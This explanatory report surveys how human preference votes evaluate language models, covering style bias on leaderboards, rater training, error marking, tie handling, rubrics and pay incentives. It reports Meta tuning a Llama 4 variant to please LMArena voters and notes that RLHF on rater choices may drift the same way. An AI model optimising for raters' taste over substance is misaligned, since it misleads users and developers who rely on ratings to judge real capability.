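Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analysed votes from people using the company's chat application. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

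Users preferred responses that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggested that people read the wait as a sign of careful thought, but some of the slower models had in fact spent longer reasoning. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the thinking had improved its answers, the correction removed part of a real advantage. Length raises the same problem, because the votes cannot show whether users liked longer responses for their length or for the information they added.

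Style control can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone has thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by the same leaderboard under its later name, LMArena, added controls for the number of emoji and for tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The organisation, now called Arena, warns that positive tone may itself be related to answer quality and that other hidden influences may remain. These controls would not correct for an invented statistic, since it adds little length and no emoji.

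Even perfect style control would remove only the second term of the formula at the start of this section, leaving s(p − 1/2). If raters judge substance correctly in a fifth of comparisons, their votes would still show only a fifth of the true lead. The correction can put two models back in the right order, but no adjustment after the vote can supply the judgements of substance that raters didn't make.

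### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model whose name ended in "Experimental" took second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users nevertheless assumed it was the same as the public release. They soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

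In its April 8 response, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and changed its rules. The unmodified version ranked below older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it, according to a summary of a report by Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

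This comes close to a natural experiment, because both entries were versions of one model. But Meta may have changed more than the style, and the difference in rank doesn't show how much each change contributed. Style was not the only reason for the public version's low rank. On Scale AI's leaderboard that September, it ranked last of 13 models without style control and 12th with it.

Developers could learn from the leaderboard what voters liked, and Meta deliberately supplied it. RLHF on raters' choices may do the same thing gradually. Even if every voter judged their own taste correctly, the ranking could mislead anyone who read it as a list of the most capable models.

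### Clarity and tone as things users want

A vote for a friendly, well organised and easy-to-follow answer may not be an error, since many people want such answers. When LMSYS introduced style control, it noted that both what a model says and how it says it matter for human preference. The uncorrected score is the better guide for a developer who wants to know which assistant people will enjoy using, because users experience the style along with the substance.

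This is a valid defence of the ratings as a measure of preference, but not of capability. Emoji don't help a program run, and a list of differences between two methods is useless if all the differences are wrong.

The argument that votes at least show what raters prefer applies to fewer votes than it seems to. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers were judging accuracy when they scored true and false answers almost equally, and Hosking and colleagues' were looking for factual errors when they trusted the authoritative responses most. Neither group was expressing a taste, and votes based on such mistaken beliefs are poor evidence even of what the raters want.

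Clarity is a harder case because explaining something well is itself a capability, and even an accurate explanation fails if its reader cannot follow it. Ordinary raters are well placed to judge clarity, since they know whether they understood. They are less able to tell whether the explanation is true, so a developer who cares about both also needs a person or system capable of checking the facts.

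## Instructions, training and the form of the question

Before hiring people who can check the facts, a developer can try to improve the judgements of its existing raters by telling them what to look for, letting them practise, or asking the question differently. These changes are more likely to help raters notice and weigh flaws than to give them knowledge they lack. For example, a general instruction to "check for errors" will not teach a rater that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

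### Three short trainings in 2021

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could tell human writing from a language model's. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers knew the right answer to every question. Each worker read five passages of just over 100 words, which were all stories, all local news articles or all recipes. People wrote some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3, wrote the rest. The worker rated each passage on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine, and gave a reason.

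The 780 workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Random guessing would give 50%. They did not seem to realise how much harder the task was with GPT-3, since they called about half of their answers "definite" in both cases. They also judged about two-thirds of the passages in the GPT-3 groups to be human-written.

Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons workers gave in 150 of the GPT-3 responses. About 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. The other 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker decided that a human had written a text because it mentioned love, "which robots know nothing about". Workers cited spelling mistakes both as evidence of a human author and as evidence of a machine.

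The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short trainings before the same GPT-3 task.

| Training | What workers did first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing extra | 50% |
| Detailed instructions | Read advice to look for repetition and false statements, and not to rely on grammar or style | 52% |
| Annotated examples | Guessed the source of three texts, then read the answer and an explanation | 55% |
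| Paired examples | Did the same with three pairs, each with one human and one machine text | 53% |

Only the annotated examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when the researchers combined the results for all three kinds of text. Accuracy rose by about 9 points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news.

The annotated examples shifted workers' attention toward content, which now made up 50% of their reasons, compared with 33% for form. This improved their accuracy only a little, while their confidence rose much more, with "definite" answers going from about 50% to 65%. If raters comparing two models were right 55% of the time, a true win rate of 60% would still appear as 51%.

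Three examples are very little training, so the result doesn't rule out that longer training could help. In an earlier pilot, graduate students in language technology mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense more often than Mechanical Turk workers did, and people can probably learn to notice these things. But more demanding training is hard to fit into short paid tasks. Clark and colleagues tried having workers rewrite passages to sound more human, but gave up because fewer than 30% of the workers stayed and more than half of the submitted work was unusable.

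### Marking errors in the text

Asking raters to point out what is wrong also makes them read for content. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) developed a method for this called Scarecrow. Crowdworkers highlighted each problem in a paragraph of news, chose one of ten categories for it, such as self-contradiction or bad arithmetic, rated its severity and explained it. They first took a training course, which paid $40 and ended in a test, and only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could continue. Ten workers marked each paragraph.

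Unlike a single overall choice, the marks showed where larger models had improved. Errors of common sense and general knowledge became steadily rarer as models grew, up to GPT-3. But arithmetic mistakes, grammatical errors and going off topic did not become noticeably rarer between models with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Measured by the amount of text marked, a single worker in a group of ten caught 14% of the bad arithmetic that the other nine marked and 3% of the false general knowledge. If ten workers each had an independent 14% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it 78% of the time, but with a 3% chance each, at least one would catch it only 26% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they leave out errors that nobody marked.

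Scarecrow deliberately avoided fact-checking. Workers gave a separate label to any claim that would need a web search, instead of looking it up. They used this label most on articles written by people, because real news is full of names, dates and figures. An invented statistic would get the same label as a genuine one. Error counts can also favour a worse model. The smallest model contradicted itself less than most of the others, probably because it was too incoherent to make a clear claim and then reverse it.

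Dou and colleagues found a clear gap between GPT-3 and human writing, while Clark and colleagues' workers could tell the two apart no better than chance. The form of the question may explain part of this difference, but Dou and colleagues also selected their workers with a test and pooled ten opinions on each text. Their main comparison used settings that made GPT-3's word choices fairly random. With the best settings tested, workers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in the human text.

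*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison, because the same professional translators judged the same texts in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. For the last task they had five options, ranging from much better on one side to much better on the other, with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers picked ten pairs of systems that were close in quality.

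Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw both translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Without the comparison, one system can lose points for an error that the other also made. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that side-by-side presentation also improved the rankings of language models that judge translations, but not their overall accuracy in locating errors.

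Song and colleagues concluded that the simple choice is cheaper but less able to detect subtle differences. In their example, a pair of English-to-German systems, both kinds of error marking favoured the same system, while the simple choice slightly favoured the other and 37% of its judgements were ties. But this pair was an exception. At the usual 5% significance level, the simple choice separated eight of the ten pairs, and each kind of error marking separated six. Nobody knows the true order of these systems, so some of the extra separations may be wrong. Still, the results don't support a general rule that marking errors makes raters more sensitive.

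*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) applies error marking to chatbot responses. Raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better of two responses. The whole task took only 9% longer than the choice alone, probably because the responses were long and raters had to read them carefully in either case. Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response.

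The raters agreed moderately on which response was better (κ = 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that some raters may have left passages unmarked because they did not bother with them, not because they disagreed. The study was meant to collect data for training a model, so it did not test whether marking passages made the choices more accurate. The responses also came from a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model would give raters fewer obvious things to mark.

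Even so, the marks would help a developer interpret the votes. If a rater prefers the plain answer about headaches and highlights "ibuprofen" in the other answer, the vote is evidence about medical accuracy. A vote is evidence about tone if the rater highlights only the friendly opening of the answer they chose.

### Ties and weak preferences

Raters who see no difference between two responses have to guess unless the form lets them declare a tie. These guesses can be useful because, in Thurstone's model, people comparing items that differ by less than the just noticeable difference are still right more than half the time. A tie option discards that information. But raters who are forced to choose may do so by length or tone, which adds a bias that ties would have kept out. Whether to allow ties therefore depends on how raters choose when they are unsure.

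A draw can also mean several things. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, each with roughly 30% to 40% draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on requests that a language model had rated as extremely easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. How close the two models were in the rankings made almost no difference. Most rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, but ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later results, including draws.

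*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a different pattern in its Chatbot Arena data, where ties were most common between models with nearly equal win rates. The two studies used different votes and grouped them differently, so both patterns could be real. Either way, a single "tie" button combines "both are right", "both are wrong" and "I can't tell". A developer would want to separate these answers, and only the last one is about the limits of the rater.

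A finer scale lets raters say how much better one response is than another. Developers sometimes then discard the weakest preferences as noise, as Bai and colleagues did in Anthropic's 2022 follow-up. For example, if the perceived quality difference varies across comparisons with a standard deviation of 1, a developer might keep only the votes where it is larger than 1 in either direction.

If a strong model is 2 units better than a weak one on average, the developer loses only 16% of the votes. If two strong models are 0.25 units apart, the developer loses 67%, and the better model's win rate among the remaining votes rises from 60% to 68%, which exaggerates its lead. A scale that mixes both kinds of pair would therefore be distorted.

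In this simple case, the better model at least stays ahead. It may not if strong preferences arise from different things than weak ones. Suppose raters make 10,000 comparisons between two strong models. In 1,000 of them, one response has a striking feature, such as an unusual format or a refusal, and raters strongly prefer model B 55% of the time. In the other 9,000 the differences are slight, and raters weakly prefer model A 55% of the time because it makes fewer small errors. Then A's overall win rate is

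(0.1 × 45%) + (0.9 × 55%) = 54%

If the developer discards the weak preferences, A's win rate falls to 45% and the ranking reverses. The discarded votes contained nearly all the evidence about small errors, which may be the main difference between two strong models. Keeping every vote and reporting the results separately by strength of preference is safer.

A study that keeps close comparisons needs enough of them to detect a small lead. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a lead, rather than the earlier 80%, requires about 2.63 / (w − 1/2)² votes, excluding ties, where w is the observed win rate. A win rate of 56% requires about 730 votes. Lee suggests estimating w from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but with 50 votes the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the resulting number of votes is only a rough guess. When there are too few votes, Lee recommends calling the comparison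 underpowered instead of treating the models as equal.

### One overall choice or a list of criteria

A developer can also replace the overall choice with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A rubric should keep a general impression from swaying raters, and it gives reasons for the score. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks of the kind large law firms do, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a deposition. The study recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience.

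Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three intended levels of quality, following prompts to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgement. For each task, a lawyer either scored one output at each level with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three outputs in pairs. Lawyers comparing outputs could not choose a tie and were instructed to go with a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss.

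| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Intended better output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the lawyers' combined judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means the reverse order. The figure of 0.908 is so high because it pools many lawyers' votes, about 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If each vote is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. An individual lawyer was much less reliable, so 66.9% is the better guide to rater accuracy, q.

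The rubrics did badly partly because the two outputs received the same points on about three-quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria. When an excellent output and a good one received different points, the excellent one scored higher only slightly more often than the good one (13.3% of all comparisons, against 11.1%). Many criteria depend on whether an output covers some point, and a strong model may cover it at every quality level. Other rubrics might work better.

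The experiment changed two things at once, because the lawyers using rubrics judged outputs one at a time and by criteria, while the others compared outputs and judged them overall. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of comparing from the effect of using criteria. Experts judged Chinese paintings on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique, both by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Their rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on scores (0.697). Comparison therefore seems to improve agreement even when the criteria stay the same, although this doesn't show that it improves accuracy. A developer who wants reasons as well as a ranking could ask which response is better on each criterion.

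### Whether prompts create realistic differences

JudgmentBench's results depend on the "excellent" outputs really being better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and thought the variation was realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent output over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good over the intermediate in 67. Other methods, such as using models of different sizes, gave up to 90% agreement, but Yang and colleagues deliberately chose one that made the comparisons harder.

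The main difficulty is length, because the output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers were not choosing on length alone, since that would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. But when 12 of them returned to judge 300 pairs in which a newly written weaker output was longer than the excellent one, their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

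Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that it helped the excellent output in the original pairs as much as it hurt it in the new ones. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L is the advantage from length, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L ≈ 0.133 and Q ≈ 0.070. About two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length, and with equal lengths the excellent output would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is uncertain, and the longer versions of the weaker outputs may have contained more useful analysis. In that case they were no longer clearly weaker, and the lawyers may have been right to choose them.

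Although the groups were small, the results by experience also cast doubt on whether the prompts created differences in quality that experienced lawyers recognise. The 14 lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the intended better output 74% of the time, while the 7 with 20 or more years picked it only 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

The prompts also moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas one real model may be more thorough and another more precise. When Yang and colleagues tested mixed profiles, pairwise choices still did better than rubrics, but GPT-5.4 was the only judge. More importantly, a strong model told to produce "intermediate" work will probably write less, while a weaker model without that instruction may write as much as a strong one normally does and misread a clause. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that the form of the question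 matters, but weaker evidence that lawyers would rank real models correctly.

### Finding where a rater pool falls to chance

A developer can measure the limits of its raters by giving them pairs with a known difference, reducing that difference in steps, and recording how often they choose correctly. Clark and colleagues' experiment had this form. GPT-3's text was closer to human writing than GPT-2's, and raters' accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. The answers to which Wu and Aji added minor or major errors are closer to what a developer needs, because one answer in each such pair was definitely more accurate.

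Suppose a developer wants to know whether its raters can judge plain-English accounts of leases. It could proceed as follows.

1. Collect 100 leases and write two correct accounts of each, similar in length but worded independently. A property lawyer checks both.
2. For each lease, toss a coin to choose one account, and make versions of it with eight, four, two and one errors, such as a wrong notice period. The other account stays correct.
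3. Recruit 100 raters and give each of them 20 pairs, all about different leases. Four pairs come from each error level, and four are controls in which both accounts are correct.
4. Record the share of correct choices at each level, which rests on 400 judgements.

The two accounts need to be worded independently. If they differed only in the errors, raters could find the errors by comparing the texts word by word, which is much easier than judging two models' responses. The coin toss stops the errors from always appearing in the account with the better style. The controls measure bias directly because both accounts are correct, so if raters choose the longer one 65% of the time, accuracy cannot be the reason.

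If raters have the same independent chance r of recognising each error, and guess when they recognise none, then with m errors their accuracy is

q = 1/2 + (1 − (1 − r)^m)/2

The table gives the result for two imaginary pools of raters.

| Planted errors | Accuracy if raters recognise 20% of errors | Accuracy if raters recognise 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 59% |
| 2 | 68% | 55% |
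| 1 | 60% | 52.5% |

By Lee's formula, 400 independent judgements give a 90% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of about 58% from guessing. The better pool would probably meet this standard at every level, while the other would become indistinguishable from guessing somewhere between four errors and two. That point depends partly on the sample size, since more judgements would reveal smaller departures from 50%. The accuracy figures are more useful because the developer can put them into the compression formula. If two models usually differ by a single error of this kind, the better pool will show only about a fifth of the true lead, and the other about a twentieth.

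The developer can also use the same pairs to test changes to the question. They could ask a second group from the same pool to mark errors before choosing, and show a third group the planted passages highlighted. If marking helps, the original raters were probably missing errors they could have noticed. If even highlighting doesn't help, the raters probably lack the knowledge to recognise the errors, and better instructions are unlikely to be enough. With 400 judgements per group at each level, the developer would usually detect an improvement of 10 percentage points but could easily miss one of 5 points.

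Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, since the mistakes an editor thinks plausible can differ from those a strong model makes. To address this, a developer could have a specialist correct actual responses from the models in question, then pair each corrected response with the original. The developer would have to reword one of the two, and could include only errors that the specialist found. The developer should also mix the test pairs in with ordinary work, because raters who know that one response contains planted errors will read more suspiciously than usual.

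## Pay, time limits and the incentive to finish quickly

In ordinary work, how carefully raters read depends partly on how much they earn for the extra reading. Askell and colleagues suspected that an implicit incentive to finish quickly was behind the 2021 plateau, but they did not measure it. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how strong this incentive can be and which kinds of pay would weaken it.

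### A model of reading time

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose a rater who reads for t seconds picks the better of two responses with probability

q = 0.5 + 0.3(1 − e^(−t/120))

A rater who reads nothing has to guess. Accuracy rises quickly with reading time at first, reaches 69% after two minutes and levels off at 80% because the rater lacks the knowledge to do better. Each comparison also takes 20 seconds for tasks such as loading the page and clicking a button.

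The table compares three ways of paying. Its last column gives the rating hours a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, calculated with the earlier formula for independent comparisons.

| Reading time | Accuracy | Hourly pay at 10¢ per task | Hourly pay at 10¢ per correct answer | Hourly pay if each error also costs 10¢ | Hours of rating needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
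| None | 50% | $18.00 | $9.00 | $0 | No number is enough |
| 20 seconds | 55% | $9.00 | $4.91 | $0.83 | 257 |
| 63 seconds | 62% | $4.34 | $2.70 | $1.06 | 75 |
| 172 seconds | 73% | $1.88 | $1.37 | $0.86 | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 78% | $1.13 | $0.87 | $0.62 | 57 |

Raters paid a flat rate per task earn less per hour the longer they spend reading. Someone who reads for five minutes earns a sixteenth as much per hour as someone who clicks immediately.

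Guessing still earns the most per hour when raters are paid only for correct answers, because a guesser is right half the time. The first second of reading makes the task 5% longer but raises the expected number of correct answers by only 0.5%. Some reading would increase earnings if the overhead were longer than 200 seconds. Overhead includes writing a request and waiting for the responses, so raters who write their own requests lose proportionally less by reading than raters who only vote.

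Guessing earns nothing once an error costs as much as a correct answer pays. Average pay per task is then proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is also the factor by which rater error shrinks a model's lead. The rater wants to maximise this divided by t + 20. Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^(t/120) = 1 + (t + 20)/120

so the best reading time is about 63 seconds, with an accuracy of about 62%. A conscientious rater who reads for five minutes reaches 78% but gives up 42% of the hourly pay.

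The developer would want raters to read for longer than that. The number of comparisons it needs is inversely proportional to the square of 2q − 1, so if it pays by the hour, it gets the most evidence for its money when raters read for 172 seconds. Even with the fine, raters stop nearly two minutes before that, and the developer needs 50% more hours of rating to get the same evidence.

Higher rates would not change the best reading time, because they multiply every figure in a column by the same number. To earn $15 an hour, a rater who reads for 63 seconds would have to be paid $1.41 for each correct answer and fined $1.41 for each error.

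People who decide quickly gather less evidence and make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The pace that earns the most depends on the penalty for a mistake and the delay before the next decision.

Few raters are as calculating as the one in the model, since many take pride in their work or worry about losing it. But a developer can fine raters for errors only when it already knows the right answer, and it hires them mostly for comparisons where it doesn't.

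### Reading against the clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading comprehension test, provides good evidence of how accuracy rises with reading time. It consists of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and Wen and colleagues later drew on these questions for their reading task. For each question, five Mechanical Turk workers had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then 5 more seconds to answer. Other workers read the whole text with no time limit.

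The hurried readers got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The majority answer of three unhurried readers was right 93.5% of the time. If the three made their mistakes independently, each alone was right about 85% of the time.

Suppose, as with GPQA, that readers either know the answer or guess. The hurried readers would then choose correctly between one right and one wrong answer 65% of the time, and the unhurried readers 90% of the time. A true win rate of 60% would appear as 53% in the hurried readers' votes and 58% in the unhurried readers' votes.

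Haste probably does less damage on most requests than on the questions Pang and colleagues collected. They paid question writers a bonus of $1.20 for each clear question that careful readers could answer and most hurried readers missed, so the collection exaggerates the value of extra time. The hurried readers' accuracy also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The researchers thought these readers had probably found better ways to search the text.

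Workers without a time limit took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer 20 questions about it. A developer could spread out the reading time in the same way, by giving one rater several pairs of responses about the same lease. If the lease takes 15 minutes to read, that averages 90 seconds per comparison over ten comparisons. But a rater who misreads a clause may get several of the ten wrong.

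Long responses take minutes to compare even when raters have no lease to read. Excluding outliers, CH-Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 419 seconds for a simple choice between two responses that drew on a source document. At 20 cents per comparison, the rate per story in the 2021 story experiment, a rater who took 419 seconds each time would earn $1.72 an hour. The developer would have to pay about $1.75 per comparison to raise that to $15.

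Spending seven minutes doesn't guarantee a correct choice either. If both labels are equally common and raters' errors are independent, κ equals (2q − 1)², where q is each rater's accuracy. The κ of 0.47 among CH-Wang and colleagues' raters would then mean an accuracy of about 84%, assuming that one response in each pair was better. Some of the disagreement presumably came from differences in taste, which more time would not remove.

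### Experiments on pay and quality

In the model, a higher flat rate never improves accuracy, but real workers sometimes respond to one. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Everyone could earn 50 cents. One group got no bonus, another got an extra dollar regardless of quality, and a third got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found.

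Workers in both bonus groups found 1.3 more typos on average than those without a bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with an average total cost of 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 in the other bonus group.

It may seem odd that an unconditional dollar improved the work. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that workers never regard payment as certain, because a requester can reject poor work, which also lowers the worker's approval rating. To test this, they told half the workers in each group that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic payment. Without a bonus, workers who had this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those who didn't. On this account, workers weigh

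(basic pay × chance of acceptance) + (bonus × chance of earning it) − cost of effort

where both chances are their own estimates. Higher pay gives them more to lose, so they work harder to avoid rejection. That motive may be weaker for raters who compare strong models, if they realise that the requester often can't tell a wrong vote from a right one.

The size and terms of the bonus also mattered. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. Making the bonus conditional on finding every typo that others had found brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

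Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks. Bonuses helped workers spot differences between pairs of images, but had little effect on transcribing handwriting, where accuracy was already 95%. Bonuses also did not help workers transcribe short recordings of heavily accented speech, even though they got only about 75% of the words right. Those who spent longer on the recordings did no better, which suggests that workers had reached the limit of their ability. In proofreading, workers found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent, though this may be because careful people are both slower and better at finding typos.

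Comparing two responses can resemble either kind of task. Checking whether a web link works is like looking for typos, and a bonus might persuade more raters to do it. A bonus would probably help less when a rater has never heard that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, which is more like struggling with an unfamiliar accent.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality before offering bonuses. For comparisons between models, a developer could measure quality by how many planted errors each rater finds. If slower raters find no more than faster ones, the developer should probably spend the bonus money on different raters.

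Earlier experiments by Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led workers to complete more tasks, but not to do each one better. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in that study made clear what work would be acceptable, so workers had less reason to do extra work to avoid rejection. Another possibility is that people who are offered more also come to think the task is worth more, and so feel no better paid. If comparisons between models work like Mason and Watts's tasks, a developer who raises the piece rate will get votes sooner, but the votes will be no more accurate.

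The more hopeful results come from tasks with checkable answers, as *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out. Where a developer has no answer key, it could reward raters for agreeing with one another and fine them for disagreeing. If the two raters have accuracies q₁ and q₂ and err independently, the first rater's average pay is proportional to

(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

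If raters are paid for agreeing with each other, one rater gains no extra pay by reading carefully when the other guesses. Two raters who always choose the longer response would agree every time and receive full pay without considering the content.

Rewarding or punishing workers by comparing their answers with others' can still improve accuracy. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) describes a study in which Horton, Chen and Shaw compared incentives for online raters. Workers with no special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and a penalty for disagreement raised this by almost half an answer. Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted, did about as well. Agreement was presumably a fair guide to the truth on those questions. When most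 raters share a mistake, as with the fluent but wrong account of a contract, the same penalty would punish the few who were right.

### Hourly pay, time targets and current rates

Workers paid by the hour do not directly lose money by reading carefully, since someone who spends five minutes on a comparison earns as much per hour as someone who spends 20 seconds. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task, were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. This was an observation rather than an experiment, and the two platforms attracted different people. Bai and colleagues were also describing the quality of the workers' conversations, not of their choices between responses.

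Slower models also reduce the hourly earnings of workers on piece rates, who might read responses faster to make up for it. Mechanical Turk workers told Bai and colleagues that some models took longer to reply. These models generated several candidate responses before showing the best, and the researchers raised the pay for conversations with them.

A company that pays by the hour also has a reason to speed up the work, and it may set time targets to do so. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers by members of the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Some of the workers surveyed had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

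A time target can undo much of the benefit of hourly pay. In the illustrative model, a 60-second target would leave 40 seconds for reading after the overhead, and accuracy would be about 59% even if the rater used the full time.

The survey has limits as evidence about accuracy. The organisations behind it campaign for better conditions, people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and data work includes many tasks other than comparing models. Workers also reported their own impressions of whether they had enough time, and nobody checked their answers. They described problems besides time too, with 87% saying they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

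Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for such time. When tasks are scarce, finishing early may only mean a longer wait, so a rater loses little by taking longer to read. But if new tasks go to whoever claims them first, raters have a reason to finish quickly and look for the next one.

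A minimum time avoids some of these problems. If the form blocks submission for two minutes, the rater loses no money by reading during that time, and accuracy in the model could reach 69%. It would stay at 50% if the rater looked at a phone instead.

Specialists earn much more. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the data-labelling company Handshake AI were paying 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to create realistic work tasks in fields from soil science to commercial flying. Writing tasks differs from comparing responses, but the figures give some idea of what specialists' time costs. PYMNTS reported rates of up to $400 an hour for lawyers.

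A high rate can still be good value if the specialist is much more accurate. If generalists and specialists take equally long over a comparison, the developer breaks even when

specialist pay / generalist pay = ((2q_s − 1) / (2q_g − 1))²

where q_s is the specialists' accuracy and q_g the generalists'. On questions like those in GPQA, the earlier estimates were 77% for specialists and 56% for people from other fields. A developer would then break even by paying specialists nearly 20 times as much, or about $300 an hour against $15. If accuracy is 90% for specialists and 85% for generalists, specialists are worth only about 30% more. This counts only random errors. Specialists may be worth more than the formula suggests where generalists share a bias that extra votes would not remove.

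### Inattention, sabotage and votes from chatbots

Good pay does not guarantee attention. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid Prolific workers £15 an hour, a very high rate for that site, to label uses of "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic or singular. Hartmann disregarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93.

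Not all of the 23 were inattentive. Each person's batch contained four comments that could be understood only by looking at the original Reddit thread. Hartmann excluded anyone who did worse than chance on these, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Of the 48 people screened, including seven local students, 20 passed both steps. The first step must therefore have removed only about eight people. The second removed the others for being in the less accurate half, and it would have removed half the group however attentive everyone was.

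Four questions are also a crude test of attention. With three possible labels, a person who guesses at random has a 41% chance of passing by getting at least two of the four right. A person who normally labels 70% of such comments correctly has an 8% chance of failing. Hartmann may therefore have excluded some people who were trying and let some who were not past the first step.

A few raters give bad ratings on purpose. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

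The arithmetic mostly supports that view. A random vote adds no information, while a deliberately wrong vote cancels an honest vote from an equally skilled rater. If 1% of raters always choose the response they believe is worse, a model's measured lead shrinks by 2%. If 10% do, it shrinks by 20%, but the order of the models stays the same unless those raters target one of them.

Cox also spoke to three contractors working on projects for OpenAI, some of which involved more than 10,000 people. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one of the three admitted using it for "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

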